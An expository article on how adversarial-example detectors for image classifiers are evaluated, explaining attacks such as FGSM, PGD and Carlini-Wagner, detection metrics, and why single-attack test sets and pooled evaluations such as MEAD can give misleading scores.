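# Evaluating adversarial-example detectors: test sets built with one attack and worst-case formal search

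## Adversarial examples, detectors and the scores used to judge them

An adversarial-example detector checks the inputs to a machine-learning classifier and flags those altered to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers usually judge a detector by counting how many inputs it labels correctly in a test set of normal and altered inputs. In most studies, a single known method produced all the altered inputs, so the score depends on both the detector and that method. An alternative is formal search, in which a solver either finds an undetected altered input close to a normal one or proves that none exists.

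### Small changes and wrong answers

The usual illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

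The changes were tiny but not random. Suppose one unit of a network adds up the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of its range, in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 0.01 × 0.1 × 784 = 0.784. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his co-authors considered this adding-up of small changes the main cause of adversarial examples. Others have proposed different causes, and Joosse's master's thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods* (2021), notes that no explanation is generally accepted.

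An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and an attack is a procedure that produces adversarial examples from normal inputs. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write C(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x and C\*(x) for the correct one. An adversarial example made from x is an input x′ close to x with C(x′) ≠ C\*(x). The definition uses the correct label of x because nobody labels x′ separately. This is harmless as long as x′ is close enough to x that a person would see the same thing in both.

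"Close" therefore needs a definition, and researchers fix one in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, specify a set of allowed perturbations for each input, which amounts to a list of everything the attacker may do. The allowed set of a normal input is the set of all inputs that count as close to it, usually those within a fixed distance, the radius. Three distances recur:

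- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root.
- L∞ is the largest single change.

If the four pixels of an image change by 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.2, the L1 distance between the original and the changed image is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. The L2 distance is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3, and the L∞ distance is 0.2.

Any claim that a detector is safe "within the allowed set" depends on the distance used to define that set. Changing the value of every pixel in a 28 × 28 image by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 7.84, an L2 distance of 0.28 and an L∞ distance of 0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 on all three. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, only the change to the whole image is allowed; with an L1 radius of 1, only the one-pixel change is. Carlini and Wagner remark that no such distance matches human perception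 perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

### ReLU networks

Many of the classifiers and detectors in this literature are ReLU networks, which process their input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, −1.2 becomes 0, and 0.7 stays 0.7. The outputs of the layers before the last are the hidden-layer values. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and returns one number per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer, and the softmax function converts logits into percentages like those for the panda. Since each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through, the network is made up of linear pieces, and each choice of which units output zero gives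 a single linear formula. With 32 such units there are at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, pieces. A solver can exploit the linearity, but the number of pieces makes it slow.

### What a detector receives and returns

One response to adversarial examples is to change the classifier until small alterations to an input no longer fool it. Another is to add a detector, which leaves the classifier unchanged and labels each input "adversarial" or "normal" before anyone uses the classifier's answer. The system can then reject a flagged input or call in a human, which *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggests for partly autonomous machines.

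Detectors differ in what they take as input. Joosse's classifier for handwritten digits has 784 input pixels, 32 hidden values and 10 logits, and he attached detectors at each of these three points. A detector on the pixels has no information about how the classifier responds to the image. One on the logits has only ten numbers, but they determine the classifier's answer. Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small network that branches off a hidden layer of the classifier.

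The detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is interpreted as the probability that the input is adversarial. Many detectors return such a score, and a threshold turns it into a label. Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial examples but also raises more false alarms, so a detector's rates of missed adversarial examples and false alarms depend on the threshold chosen.

Detectors also differ in what they learn from. Metzen and colleagues first trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then ran an attack on each of 45,000 training images, froze the classifier, and trained the detector to tell the originals (label 0) from the altered copies (label 1). This type of detector is called supervised. An unsupervised detector learns from normal inputs only and flags whatever departs from them. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues,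 2022) tested two of these, feature squeezing and MagNet. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image with those for a simplified copy of it. MagNet relies partly on reconstruction error. It includes a network trained to reproduce normal images, and it treats an image as suspect if this network reproduces it badly.

Supervised detectors are trained on adversarial examples, which helps them but also ties them to the attack that produced those examples. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), which proposes an unsupervised detector and so has a stake in the comparison, concedes that supervised detectors usually perform better but warns that they may do poorly on new types of adversarial example. Training on normal inputs instead avoids this dependence, but someone still has to choose an attack for the test.

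### Three attacks

Most attacks on neural networks use the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with the panda, takes one step. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

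x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the loss and y the correct label. If three pixels have gradients of 2.1, −0.003 and 0.4, and ε is 0.1, they move by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1: the method keeps the directions and throws away the sizes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the method moves the input back to the nearest point in the set. Mądry and colleagues run it from several random points in the allowed set so that the result does not depend on a single start.

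The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ its size, and f a function that falls to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and the attack tries different values to find the smallest that still succeeds.

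None of these methods searches the whole allowed set. FGSM tries one point, and the other two take a series of steps that can end at a local optimum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this limits PGD by running it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do significantly better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks miss. Their experiment used a classifier with no detector attached, and an input that fools a classifier badly does not necessarily evade a detector.

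### Counting hits and misses

To build an attack-specific test set, a researcher takes normal inputs that the classifier labels correctly, runs one attack on them and keeps the altered inputs that the classifier now gets wrong. Suppose the test set has 100 normal inputs and 100 adversarial examples, and the detector flags 90 of the adversarial examples and 5 of the normal inputs. The confusion matrix then contains 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 5 false positives and 95 true negatives, where "positive" means that the detector flagged the input as adversarial.

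| | Actually adversarial | Actually normal |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled adversarial | 90 true positives | 5 false positives |
| Labelled normal | 10 false negatives | 95 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, here (90 + 95) / 200 = 92.5%. The false negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector labels normal, 10 / 100 = 10%. The detection rate is the remaining 90%. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, 5 / 100 = 5%. Which error is worse depends on the use. In Joosse's example, a security-critical system may tolerate false alarms but not missed attacks.

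Joosse points out that accuracy is a fair summary only when there are about as many adversarial inputs as normal ones. If the same detector is given 100,000 inputs, 100 of them adversarial, it catches 90 of those and raises 4,995 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 95%, while a program that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

All these figures assume one threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen normal input. For example, if four adversarial examples score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four normal inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial example has the higher score in 13 of the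 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 81%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

A user who needs to catch nearly every adversarial example will care more about the false positive rate at 95% detection. In the example with 100 inputs of each kind, this is the share of normal inputs the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 of the 100 adversarial examples. If it flags 30 normal inputs, the rate is 30%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still flag many normal inputs. When Granese and colleagues tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 against PGD with the usual loss and an L1 limit, the AUROC averaged 92.8%, but the detector flagged 25.1% of the normal images at 95% detection.

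### What the score leaves open

Each of these scores takes its adversarial examples from the test set, which contains very few of those that could exist. If each pixel of an 8-bit, 28 × 28 image can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ allowed images, a number with 375 digits. Most of them may well be harmless. An attack-specific test set typically contains one altered copy of each normal image, the one its attack produced.

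Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained against one attack also caught adversarial examples from similar and weaker attacks. But *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that ran several detectors against the same attacks, reports that results can be uneven across attacks. A supervised detector that uses statistics of natural images caught 99.89% of the adversarial examples made by slightly shifting and rotating pictures, but 33.36% of those from Square Attack, which searches at random for a damaging change. Its false positive rate was 0.54% in both cases, so the difference could not be seen from its results on normal inputs.

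Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a classifier to resist attack, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried. The earlier measurement was correct for the attacks it included. A detector's 99% score may also be correct for the attacks in its test, but it leaves open how well the detector would handle others.

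## How the chosen attack enters a detector's test score

Let A be an attack and A(x) the altered input that it makes from a normal input x. Let D(x) be the detector's label, and let C(x) and C\*(x) stand, as before, for the classifier's label and the correct one. On an attack-specific test set, the false negative rate estimates

FNR(A) = Pr[ D(A(x)) = "normal" | C(x) = C\*(x) and C(A(x)) ≠ C\*(x) ],

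where the bar means "given that" and the condition after it reflects how researchers build such a test set.

The attack A appears on both sides of the conditioning bar. On the left, the score uses the detector's answer only at A(x), a single point of the allowed set. On the right, the score includes x only if A fools the classifier on it, and one attack may succeed on an input where another fails. Two attacks therefore test the same detector at different points, and often on different inputs.

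The condition on the right excludes failed attacks because an attack could otherwise get past almost any detector by leaving the input unchanged. For this reason, when Metzen and colleagues evaluated their attack on the classifier and detector together, they ignored altered images that the classifier still got right. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2023) also excludes failed attacks, along with images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

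Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, divide by all the test inputs instead. Their undetected rate is the share of inputs whose altered version both fools the classifier and passes the detector. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) makes the same case: against a system with a detector, an attack succeeds only if it does both. A product links the two measures:

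undetected rate = success rate × false negative rate.

In one of Qin and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner attack pushed 89% of the images into a chosen wrong class, and 8% of all images both reached that class and passed the detector. The undetected rate was therefore 8%, and the false negative rate was 8/89, or about 9%. The undetected rate is closer to what an operator cares about, since an attack that rarely works does little harm even if the detector never catches it. This rate is not conditioned on the attack A succeeding, but it still depends on A because it is measured on the attacked images A(x).

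### An example with two coordinates

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier assigns class B when x₁ + x₂ is above 1 and class A otherwise. The detector flags inputs whose sum is above 1.1. The test set has four inputs of class A, and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2.

One attack always adds 0.2 to both coordinates. This is FGSM with ε = 0.2, since raising either coordinate moves the classifier towards B. A second attack raises both coordinates equally and stops when their sum reaches 1.02, similar to methods that look for the smallest successful change.

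| Input | Original sum | Sum after the full step | Sum after the attack that stops at 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.375, 0.375) | 0.75 | 1.15, flagged | 1.02, not flagged |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2, flagged | 1.02, not flagged |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.9 | 1.3, flagged | 1.02, not flagged |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.9, attack failed | 0.9, attack failed |

Both attacks fail on the fourth input, so neither test counts it. The detector catches 3 of 3 adversarial examples from the full-step attack and 0 of 3 from the other. Its false negative rate is therefore 0% in one test and 100% in the other, with the same classifier, detector, inputs and allowed set. An attack that took the full step on some inputs and stopped early on others would give a rate of one third or two thirds. A solver can separately determine whether an undetected adversarial example exists near each input, without running either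 attack.

### Where the altered inputs lie

In the example, when an input's sum is between 1 and 1.1, the classifier already outputs B but the detector does not yet flag the input. The full step moves all three inputs past this range, while the other attack produces inputs inside it.

Granese and colleagues gave a similar illustration using a classifier for two overlapping clouds of points. They ran PGD with two different losses, the usual one and the Gini impurity score. The Gini score is 1 − √(Σq²), where the q are the classifier's class probabilities. It is about 0.29 when two classes have 50% each and about 0.01 when one has 99%, so maximising it moves points towards where the classifier is undecided. The usual loss moved points well into the other class's region, while the Gini score gathered them around the class boundary. Detectors trained on one kind of point lost accuracy on the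 other. The loss may not account for the whole effect, because the attacks also used different radii, 1.2 for the usual loss and 5 for the Gini score, chosen so that each left the classifier at 50% accuracy.

An altered image's distance from the original does not determine whether a detector flags it, either. Puccetti and colleagues looked for altered images with nearly equal distances and opposite verdicts, and found some. In one CIFAR-10 pair, images made by the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks had the same L2 distance, 33.87, and almost the same L∞ distance, 0.867 and 0.864. MagNet and feature squeezing both flagged the Carlini-Wagner image and missed the elastic-net one. These cases are hand-picked, but they show that giving the size of the changes does not fully describe a test.

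### How large the changes are

The size of the change to an image still matters a good deal. Puccetti and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the two detectors' verdicts from measurements of the change alone. It predicted MagNet's verdict correctly for 83% of images from the L2 distance, and for 91% from four distances together. It was correct for 70% using the number of altered values, which doesn't measure how much each value changed.

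Attacks typically differ in the size and shape of the changes they make, even to the same images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which introduced the detector of that name, lists these for eleven attacks on 100 images from each of three collections. On the MNIST digits, FGSM's changes measured 5.9 in L2 and 0.30 in L∞. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that keeps L2 small made smaller changes in L2 (2.9) but larger ones in L∞ (0.66). Another version altered fewer than 5% of the pixels, some of them by almost the full range from black to white. A detector that reacts to faint changes across the whole image may do well against FGSM and badly against this last attack.

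### Which inputs drop out

An attack also selects its own test inputs. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the attacker adds the same step to both coordinates of every input, and vary the step:

| Step | Inputs that fool the classifier | Of these, undetected | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.11 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The rate falls, rises and falls again. A larger step moves some inputs out of the blind strip, which lowers the rate. It also adds inputs on which the smaller step failed, and these may land inside the strip, which raises the rate. The detector applies the same rule throughout, although someone who saw only the last column might think it behaves erratically.

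Real attacks differ widely in how many inputs they succeed on. In *Feature Squeezing*, FGSM fooled the MNIST classifier on 46 of the 100 images, while the Carlini-Wagner attacks fooled it on 99 or all 100. A false negative rate for FGSM, computed on its successful examples, would therefore describe fewer than half of the images, probably those closest to a class boundary.

Granese and colleagues found that a detector sometimes scored worse against a single attack than against several at once, even though missing any one of the several attacks counted as a miss. They traced this to the exclusion of images on which an attack fails. Suppose that one attack fails on an image, three others succeed, and the detector catches all three. The image counts as a success for the detector in the joint test, but it is left out of the test that uses only the failed attack.

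The effect can also be negligible. Joosse's classifier labelled about 9,570 of 10,000 test images correctly, and FGSM with ε = 0.1 fooled it on 9,540 of them, so failed attacks removed only about 30 images. Any dependence on FGSM in his test scores must come from something other than these removals.

### The threshold

The false positive rate at 95% detection depends on the chosen attack. The researcher sets the detector's threshold to catch 95% of that attack's adversarial examples, then measures what fraction of normal inputs the detector flags at that threshold.

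We now add four normal inputs of class B to the example, with sums 1.05, 1.08, 1.12 and 1.4, which makes eight normal inputs in total. The four new inputs are not attacked. The detector uses the sum as its score, and its threshold can be moved. With three adversarial examples, 95% detection means catching all of them.

- For the full-step attack, flagging sums of 1.15 and above is enough. This flags one normal input of eight, or 12.5%.
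- For the attack that stops at 1.02, the detector must flag sums of 1.02 and above. This flags all four inputs of class B, or 50%.

The AUROC also depends on the attack, even though it doesn't use a single threshold. Each full-step example has a higher sum than seven of the eight normal inputs, which gives 87.5%. Each example at 1.02 has a higher sum than four of the eight, which gives 50%, no better than guessing. Real detectors show the same dependence. Granese and colleagues measured a 25.1% false positive rate for feature squeezing at 95% detection, and this rate rose to 67.6% when PGD used the Gini score instead of the usual loss.

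A researcher can avoid this by setting the threshold on normal inputs alone. Qin and colleagues' detector relies on reconstruction error, as MagNet partly does. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of that error on normal validation images, so 5% of those images raise a false alarm whatever the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which also fixes the threshold using only normal inputs. With either threshold, the detection rate still depends on the attack.

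### The mix behind accuracy

Accuracy combines the detector's results on adversarial and normal inputs:

accuracy = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate),

where p is the share of adversarial examples in the test set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* points out that an accuracy of 60% can be very useful, if the errors are all missed attacks and there are no false alarms, or worthless, if the detector also flags many natural images.

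The chosen attack affects the score through the detection rate and often through p. A detector that catches half of all adversarial examples and flags 5% of normal inputs might be tested on 100 normal images and whatever adversarial examples the attack produces from them. If the attack succeeds on all 100, accuracy is (50 + 95) / 200 = 72.5%. If it succeeds on 46, as FGSM did in *Feature Squeezing*, accuracy is (23 + 95) / 146 = 80.8%. The weaker attack gives the higher accuracy even though the detector catches half of the adversarial examples in both cases.

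Joosse kept the classes equal by including a normal image only if its FGSM-altered copy fooled the classifier. This keeps p at one half, but it makes the selection of normal images depend on the attack too. In their main experiments, Metzen and colleagues kept every test image and paired it with its altered copy, even if the copy failed to fool the classifier, so the detector has to flag those failures too. Under this scoring, the detection rate for the full-step attack in the example is 3 out of 4 instead of 3 out of 3, because the detector does not flag the fourth input at 0.9.

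### The score that does not depend on the attack

The false positive rate on normal inputs is Pr[ D(x) = "adversarial" ], which does not depend on the attack A. At the fixed threshold of 1.1, the detector in the example flags 2 of the 8 normal inputs, those with sums 1.12 and 1.4, whichever attack the researcher runs.

This holds only if the attack was not used to choose the detector, the threshold or the sample of normal inputs. The attack influences a supervised detector if it also generated the detector's training examples. It influences the threshold when the score is the false positive rate at 95% detection, because the threshold is set to detect 95% of the attack's examples. It influences the sample when normal inputs are kept only if the attack succeeded on them.

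The inputs must also be unaltered. If an attack alters an input and the classifier still gets it right, the input is not adversarial, so flagging it is a false positive, but one that depends on the attack. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) exploits this by altering texts so that the classifier stays right and the detector raises an alarm. One detector's false positive rate on such texts ranged from 40% to 80%. The attack did not cause all of the alarms, since the detectors already mislabelled some of the original texts.

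### Training and testing on the same attack

With a supervised detector, the attack usually generates the adversarial examples for both training and testing. Suppose someone trains a detector on the four inputs of class A and the three successful full-step examples. The highest normal sum is 0.9 and the lowest adversarial sum is 1.15, so any cut-off between them separates the two groups without error. The training data therefore give no basis for choosing 1.0, which would close the blind strip, over 1.1, which leaves it open. A test on new inputs with sums of 0.75 to 0.9 will not reveal the difference either, because the full step again raises their sums to 1.15 or more.

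Researchers keep training and test images separate, which guards against a detector that has only memorised its training images. But a detector can still score well by learning the patterns the attack leaves in images, because those patterns are the same in both sets.

The size of the changes a detector is trained on affects what it learns. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) describes the learned boundaries as nested rings around the normal images. Training on large changes puts the ring far out, so the detector misses smaller changes that fall inside it. Metzen and colleagues likewise found that detectors trained on small changes coped with larger ones from the same attack, but that the reverse worked poorly. In one exception, on a set of photographs in ten classes, a detector trained on the smallest changes of one attack did no better than chance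 on them, while a detector trained on changes three times as large reached 78% accuracy on the small ones. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the small changes were detectable and that the training had got stuck. Same-attack scores can therefore also understate how detectable an attack is, though this seems rarer.

Detectors are still commonly trained and tested on the same attack. In what *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the standard setting, each of five attack families gets its own detector, trained and tested on that family alone. An operator who does not know which attack is coming cannot tell which of the five detectors to use. The study also trains a detector on PGD and tests it on the other four families. *NeuroTrace* (2026) also starts with same-attack tests, then trains one detector on a mixture of attacks. Because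 that detector was trained on every attack in the test, the paper does not call the result "attack-agnostic". It also trains a detector on attacks that use the classifier's internals and tests it on attacks that can only query the classifier, and vice versa.

### Is a known attack a fair sample?

One argument for testing with a known attack is that real attackers download known attacks, so the test fairly samples what a detector will face. This has some merit, because attacks that follow the classifier's gradient resemble each other, and a detector trained on one often detects the rest. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM reached a macro-F1 score, which weights both classes equally, of 99.25% on other gradient attacks, but only 84.39% on a dissimilar attack called TIPIM. If an operator knew that every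 attacker would use FGSM at one setting, the right test would use FGSM at that setting.

An attack-specific test set samples inputs, often thousands of them, but it contains only one attack, which the researcher picked. Suppose a detector misses none of 1,000 adversarial examples made from randomly drawn inputs. A standard calculation then puts its false negative rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for new inputs under the same attack. Ten thousand more images would tighten this bound but would not measure how often the detector misses examples from a second attack. In the two-coordinate example, more inputs like the first three would only confirm both answers, 0% and 100%.

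A detector's verdicts on some attacks don't always predict its verdicts on another, which makes it hard to choose one attack to represent the rest. Puccetti and colleagues used 222 configurations of ten attacks, training a predictor of detector verdicts on nine attacks and testing it on the tenth. When they left out the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, the predictions were always right for both detectors, MagNet and feature squeezing. When they left out the Carlini-Wagner attack, the predictions were right for 40% of images with MagNet and 32% with feature squeezing, which is worse than chance. They suggest grouping attacks by the changes they make to images and testing one from each group. This would be an improvement, but the groups can only cover attacks that someone has already run.

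*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four intrusion detectors, which are programs that look for attacks in network traffic. All four had near-perfect accuracy on known attacks and held up well when the researchers slightly altered the traffic of those attacks, but they missed between 24% and 77% of the traffic from attack families absent from their training. The percentages do not carry over to images, because a new family of network attack differs from an old one more than FGSM differs from PGD. But the defence also relies on inferring good results on other attacks from good results on known ones, and that inference failed for these detectors.

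A fair sample would also require attackers to choose their methods without regard to the detector. An attacker who can submit inputs and see which ones get through has no reason to ignore the detector. Against the detector in the example, such an attacker would try the full step, see it fail three times, and take smaller steps.

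## Testing with many attacks instead of one

A tester can imitate such an attacker with pooled-attack evaluation, which means running several attacks on each normal input and counting a miss if any of them evades the detector. Granese and colleagues proposed a version called MEAD in 2022. They argued that tests with a single attack overstate how well detectors work and can rank them in the wrong order.

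### The counting rule

The tester first fixes a distance and a radius, then runs every attack in the pool on each normal input x. Altered inputs that fail to fool the classifier drop out, and the detector labels the rest. Write S(x) for the set of attacks that fool the classifier on x. Then x counts as

- a true positive if S(x) is not empty and D(A(x)) = "adversarial" for every attack A in S(x);
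- a false negative if D(A(x)) = "normal" for at least one attack A in S(x).

If no attack succeeds on x, then x adds nothing to either count. The unaltered inputs give the true negatives and false positives, as usual.

Granese and colleagues' formula for a true positive is stricter than their description in words, because it also requires every attack in the pool to fool the classifier. Read literally, it would exclude every image on which even one attack fails. The definitions above follow the description, which includes such images.

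A pool counts each input once, however many attacks succeed on it, while a test set that mixes several attacks counts every adversarial example separately. Suppose four attacks each fool the classifier on the same 100 images, and the detector misses 10 examples from each attack. A mixed test set of 400 examples gives a false negative rate of 10%. The pooled rate is 10% if the detector misses the same ten images for every attack, and 40% if it misses different images for each. If the misses are independent across attacks, the pooled rate is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and with twelve such attacks it would be about 72%.

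### Four objectives

FGSM and PGD can climb any function of the classifier's output, so changing that function (the objective) gives a new attack. MEAD uses four objectives. Two of them are the usual loss and the Gini score. The other two measure how far the class probabilities have moved from those of the original image. With q for the original probabilities and q′ for the new ones, they are

Kullback-Leibler divergence = Σ q · log(q / q′),

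Fisher-Rao distance = 2 · arccos(Σ √(q · q′)).

If an attack turns probabilities of 90% and 10% into 10% and 90%, the first is about 1.76 and the second about 1.85.

In the demonstration with two clouds of points, a detector trained on points made with the usual loss was right on 71% of points when the test used the same loss and 62% when it used the Gini score. A detector trained on Gini points was right on 87% when the test also used Gini, but only 63% when it used the usual loss. A detector trained on both kinds scored 66.3% on the usual loss and 79.8% on Gini. On each test, it did worse than the detector trained only on that kind of point and better than the detector trained only on the other kind. The data set had only 600 points, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the drop from 87% to 63% is large.

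### Five detectors under MEAD

The main experiments used five detectors published between 2017 and 2020. Besides feature squeezing and MagNet, these were three supervised ones:

- NSS, which uses statistics of natural images;
- KD-BU, which estimates how common an input's last hidden-layer values are among normal inputs and how uncertain the classifier is;
- LID, which looks at the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours in the hidden layers.

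Granese and colleagues trained these three on PGD examples with an L∞ radius of 0.03125, then tested them on many other attacks as well. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under an L1 limit, averaged over seven radii. FPR95 is the false positive rate at 95% detection.

| Detector | AUROC, usual objective | AUROC, worst single objective | AUROC, pooled | FPR95, usual objective | FPR95, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
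| Feature squeezing | 92.8% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 25.1% | 64.8% |
| NSS | 67.4% | 67.1% | 62.9% | 75.7% | 81.6% |
| KD-BU | 70.0% | 69.8% | 50.9% | 88.6% | 95.7% |
| LID | 69.6% | 69.1% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 95.4% |
| MagNet | 49.8% | 49.1% | 49.6% | 93.5% | 93.7% |

Feature squeezing looked like a good detector under the usual objective, but in the pooled test, catching 95% of the attacked images would have meant false alarms on almost two thirds of normal ones. NSS rose from fourth of five detectors under the usual objective to second in the pooled test, which supports the complaint about misleading comparisons.

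For KD-BU and LID, the pooled AUROC is almost 19 percentage points below the lowest AUROC against any single objective. This happens when different attacks evade the detector on different images. At an L1 radius of 40, LID's lowest AUROC against any single objective was 83.8%, while its pooled AUROC was 54.9%. MagNet's AUROC barely changed in the table because it was already close to chance. MagNet did much better against L∞ attacks, and its AUROC still fell only from 79.2% under the usual objective to 78.0% pooled. The L∞ attacks seem to evade MagNet on many of the same images, so when it catches the hardest version of an image, it usually catches the other versions too.

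No single objective could have replaced the pool, because the objective that was hardest for one detector was easier for another. At an L1 radius of 40, when feature squeezing detected 95% of attacks, it also flagged 4.8% of normal images if the attacks used the Kullback-Leibler objective and 68.1% if they used Gini. At the same detection rate, LID flagged 32.6% against Gini and 63.3% against Fisher-Rao.

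On MNIST, the pool usually made less difference. Feature squeezing's AUROC under L1 attacks fell from 83.4% with the usual objective to 79.8% with the pool, but KD-BU's fell further, from 59.9% to 45.6%.

### When the pool gives a better score

In the table, feature squeezing scored slightly better against the pool (75.4%) than against Gini alone (73.5%). As with single attacks, the difference comes from images that are left out because the attack fails on them. At an L1 radius of 40, the usual objective fooled the classifier on 95% of images, while the Gini objective fooled it on only 70%. At least a quarter of the images are therefore missing from the Gini test but included in the pooled test, and feature squeezing catches most of the attacks on them.

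A rough calculation shows that this is enough. Feature squeezing had an AUROC of 71.4% on the Gini examples at that radius and 99.0% on those from the usual objective. If the first figure applies to 70% of images and the second to another 25%, the average is 78.7%. The actual pooled figure, 74.6%, is lower because the pool takes each image's least suspicious version, which is not always the one made with Gini.

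The two-coordinate example shows the same effect. Pool the attack that adds 0.08 to both coordinates with the one that adds 0.2:

| Attack | Inputs that fool the classifier | Of these, undetected | False negative rate | Undetected rate (of all 4 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.08 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| Step of 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Both, pooled | 3 | 1 | 33% | 25% |

The small step fools the classifier only on the input with sum 0.9, and the detector misses it. The large step also fools the classifier on two more inputs, but the detector catches both, so the false negative rate falls from 100% to 33%. The last column shows the undetected rate, which divides the misses by all test inputs, as Qin and colleagues do. Adding an attack to the pool can never lower this rate, because an input counts as missed once any attack gets it past the detector. The undetected rate is therefore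 the one to report when adding attacks should never make a detector look better.

### Reading a pooled score

A detector that guesses at random has a pooled AUROC below 50% when more than one attack succeeds on each image. A detector catches all attacked versions of an image only if the lowest of their scores is above the threshold, so the pooled AUROC is the probability that this lowest score is higher than the score of a random normal image. If a detector gives every input an independent random score and k attacks succeed on each image, the normal image has the lowest of the k + 1 scores with probability 1/(k + 1), so the AUROC is 20% for four attacks and 10% for nine. Granese and colleagues describe KD-BU as worse than a random detector in most settings. Its pooled AUROC against L∞ attacks was 36.8%, which is poor, but between eight and ten of these attacks succeeded per image on average,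 so a random detector would have scored about 10%.

For the same reason, scores from pools of different sizes are hard to compare. MEAD's L1 pools contain four attacks each, and most of its L∞ pools contain twelve or thirteen. DeepFool, which looks for a small change to the input by treating the classifier as linear, is in a pool by itself. Granese and colleagues found L∞ attacks the hardest to detect and attributed this to the larger pools.

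The pools also never combine attacks with different radii, although an attacker allowed an L1 radius of 40 can also use attacks that stay within 20. For NSS, the pooled AUROC rose from 63.5% at a radius of 20 to 76.1% at a radius of 40. New images entering the test can explain little of this rise, because the usual objective fooled the classifier on 95% of images at both radii. The larger radius gives the attacker more options, but PGD made bigger changes with it, and these were easier for NSS to detect. If the pool at radius 40 had included the attacks from radius 20, the score would have stayed near 63.5% or fallen below it.

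A detector's performance against a pool of attacks can depend on how it was trained. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) combined several detectors that use the classifier's logits and evaluated the combination under MEAD. Against a pool of 13 attacks with an L∞ radius of 0.125, the combination's AUROC was 79.5 percentage points above NSS's, so NSS scored at most 20.5%. NSS did slightly better than the combination against L∞ attacks with small radii, similar to those in its training.

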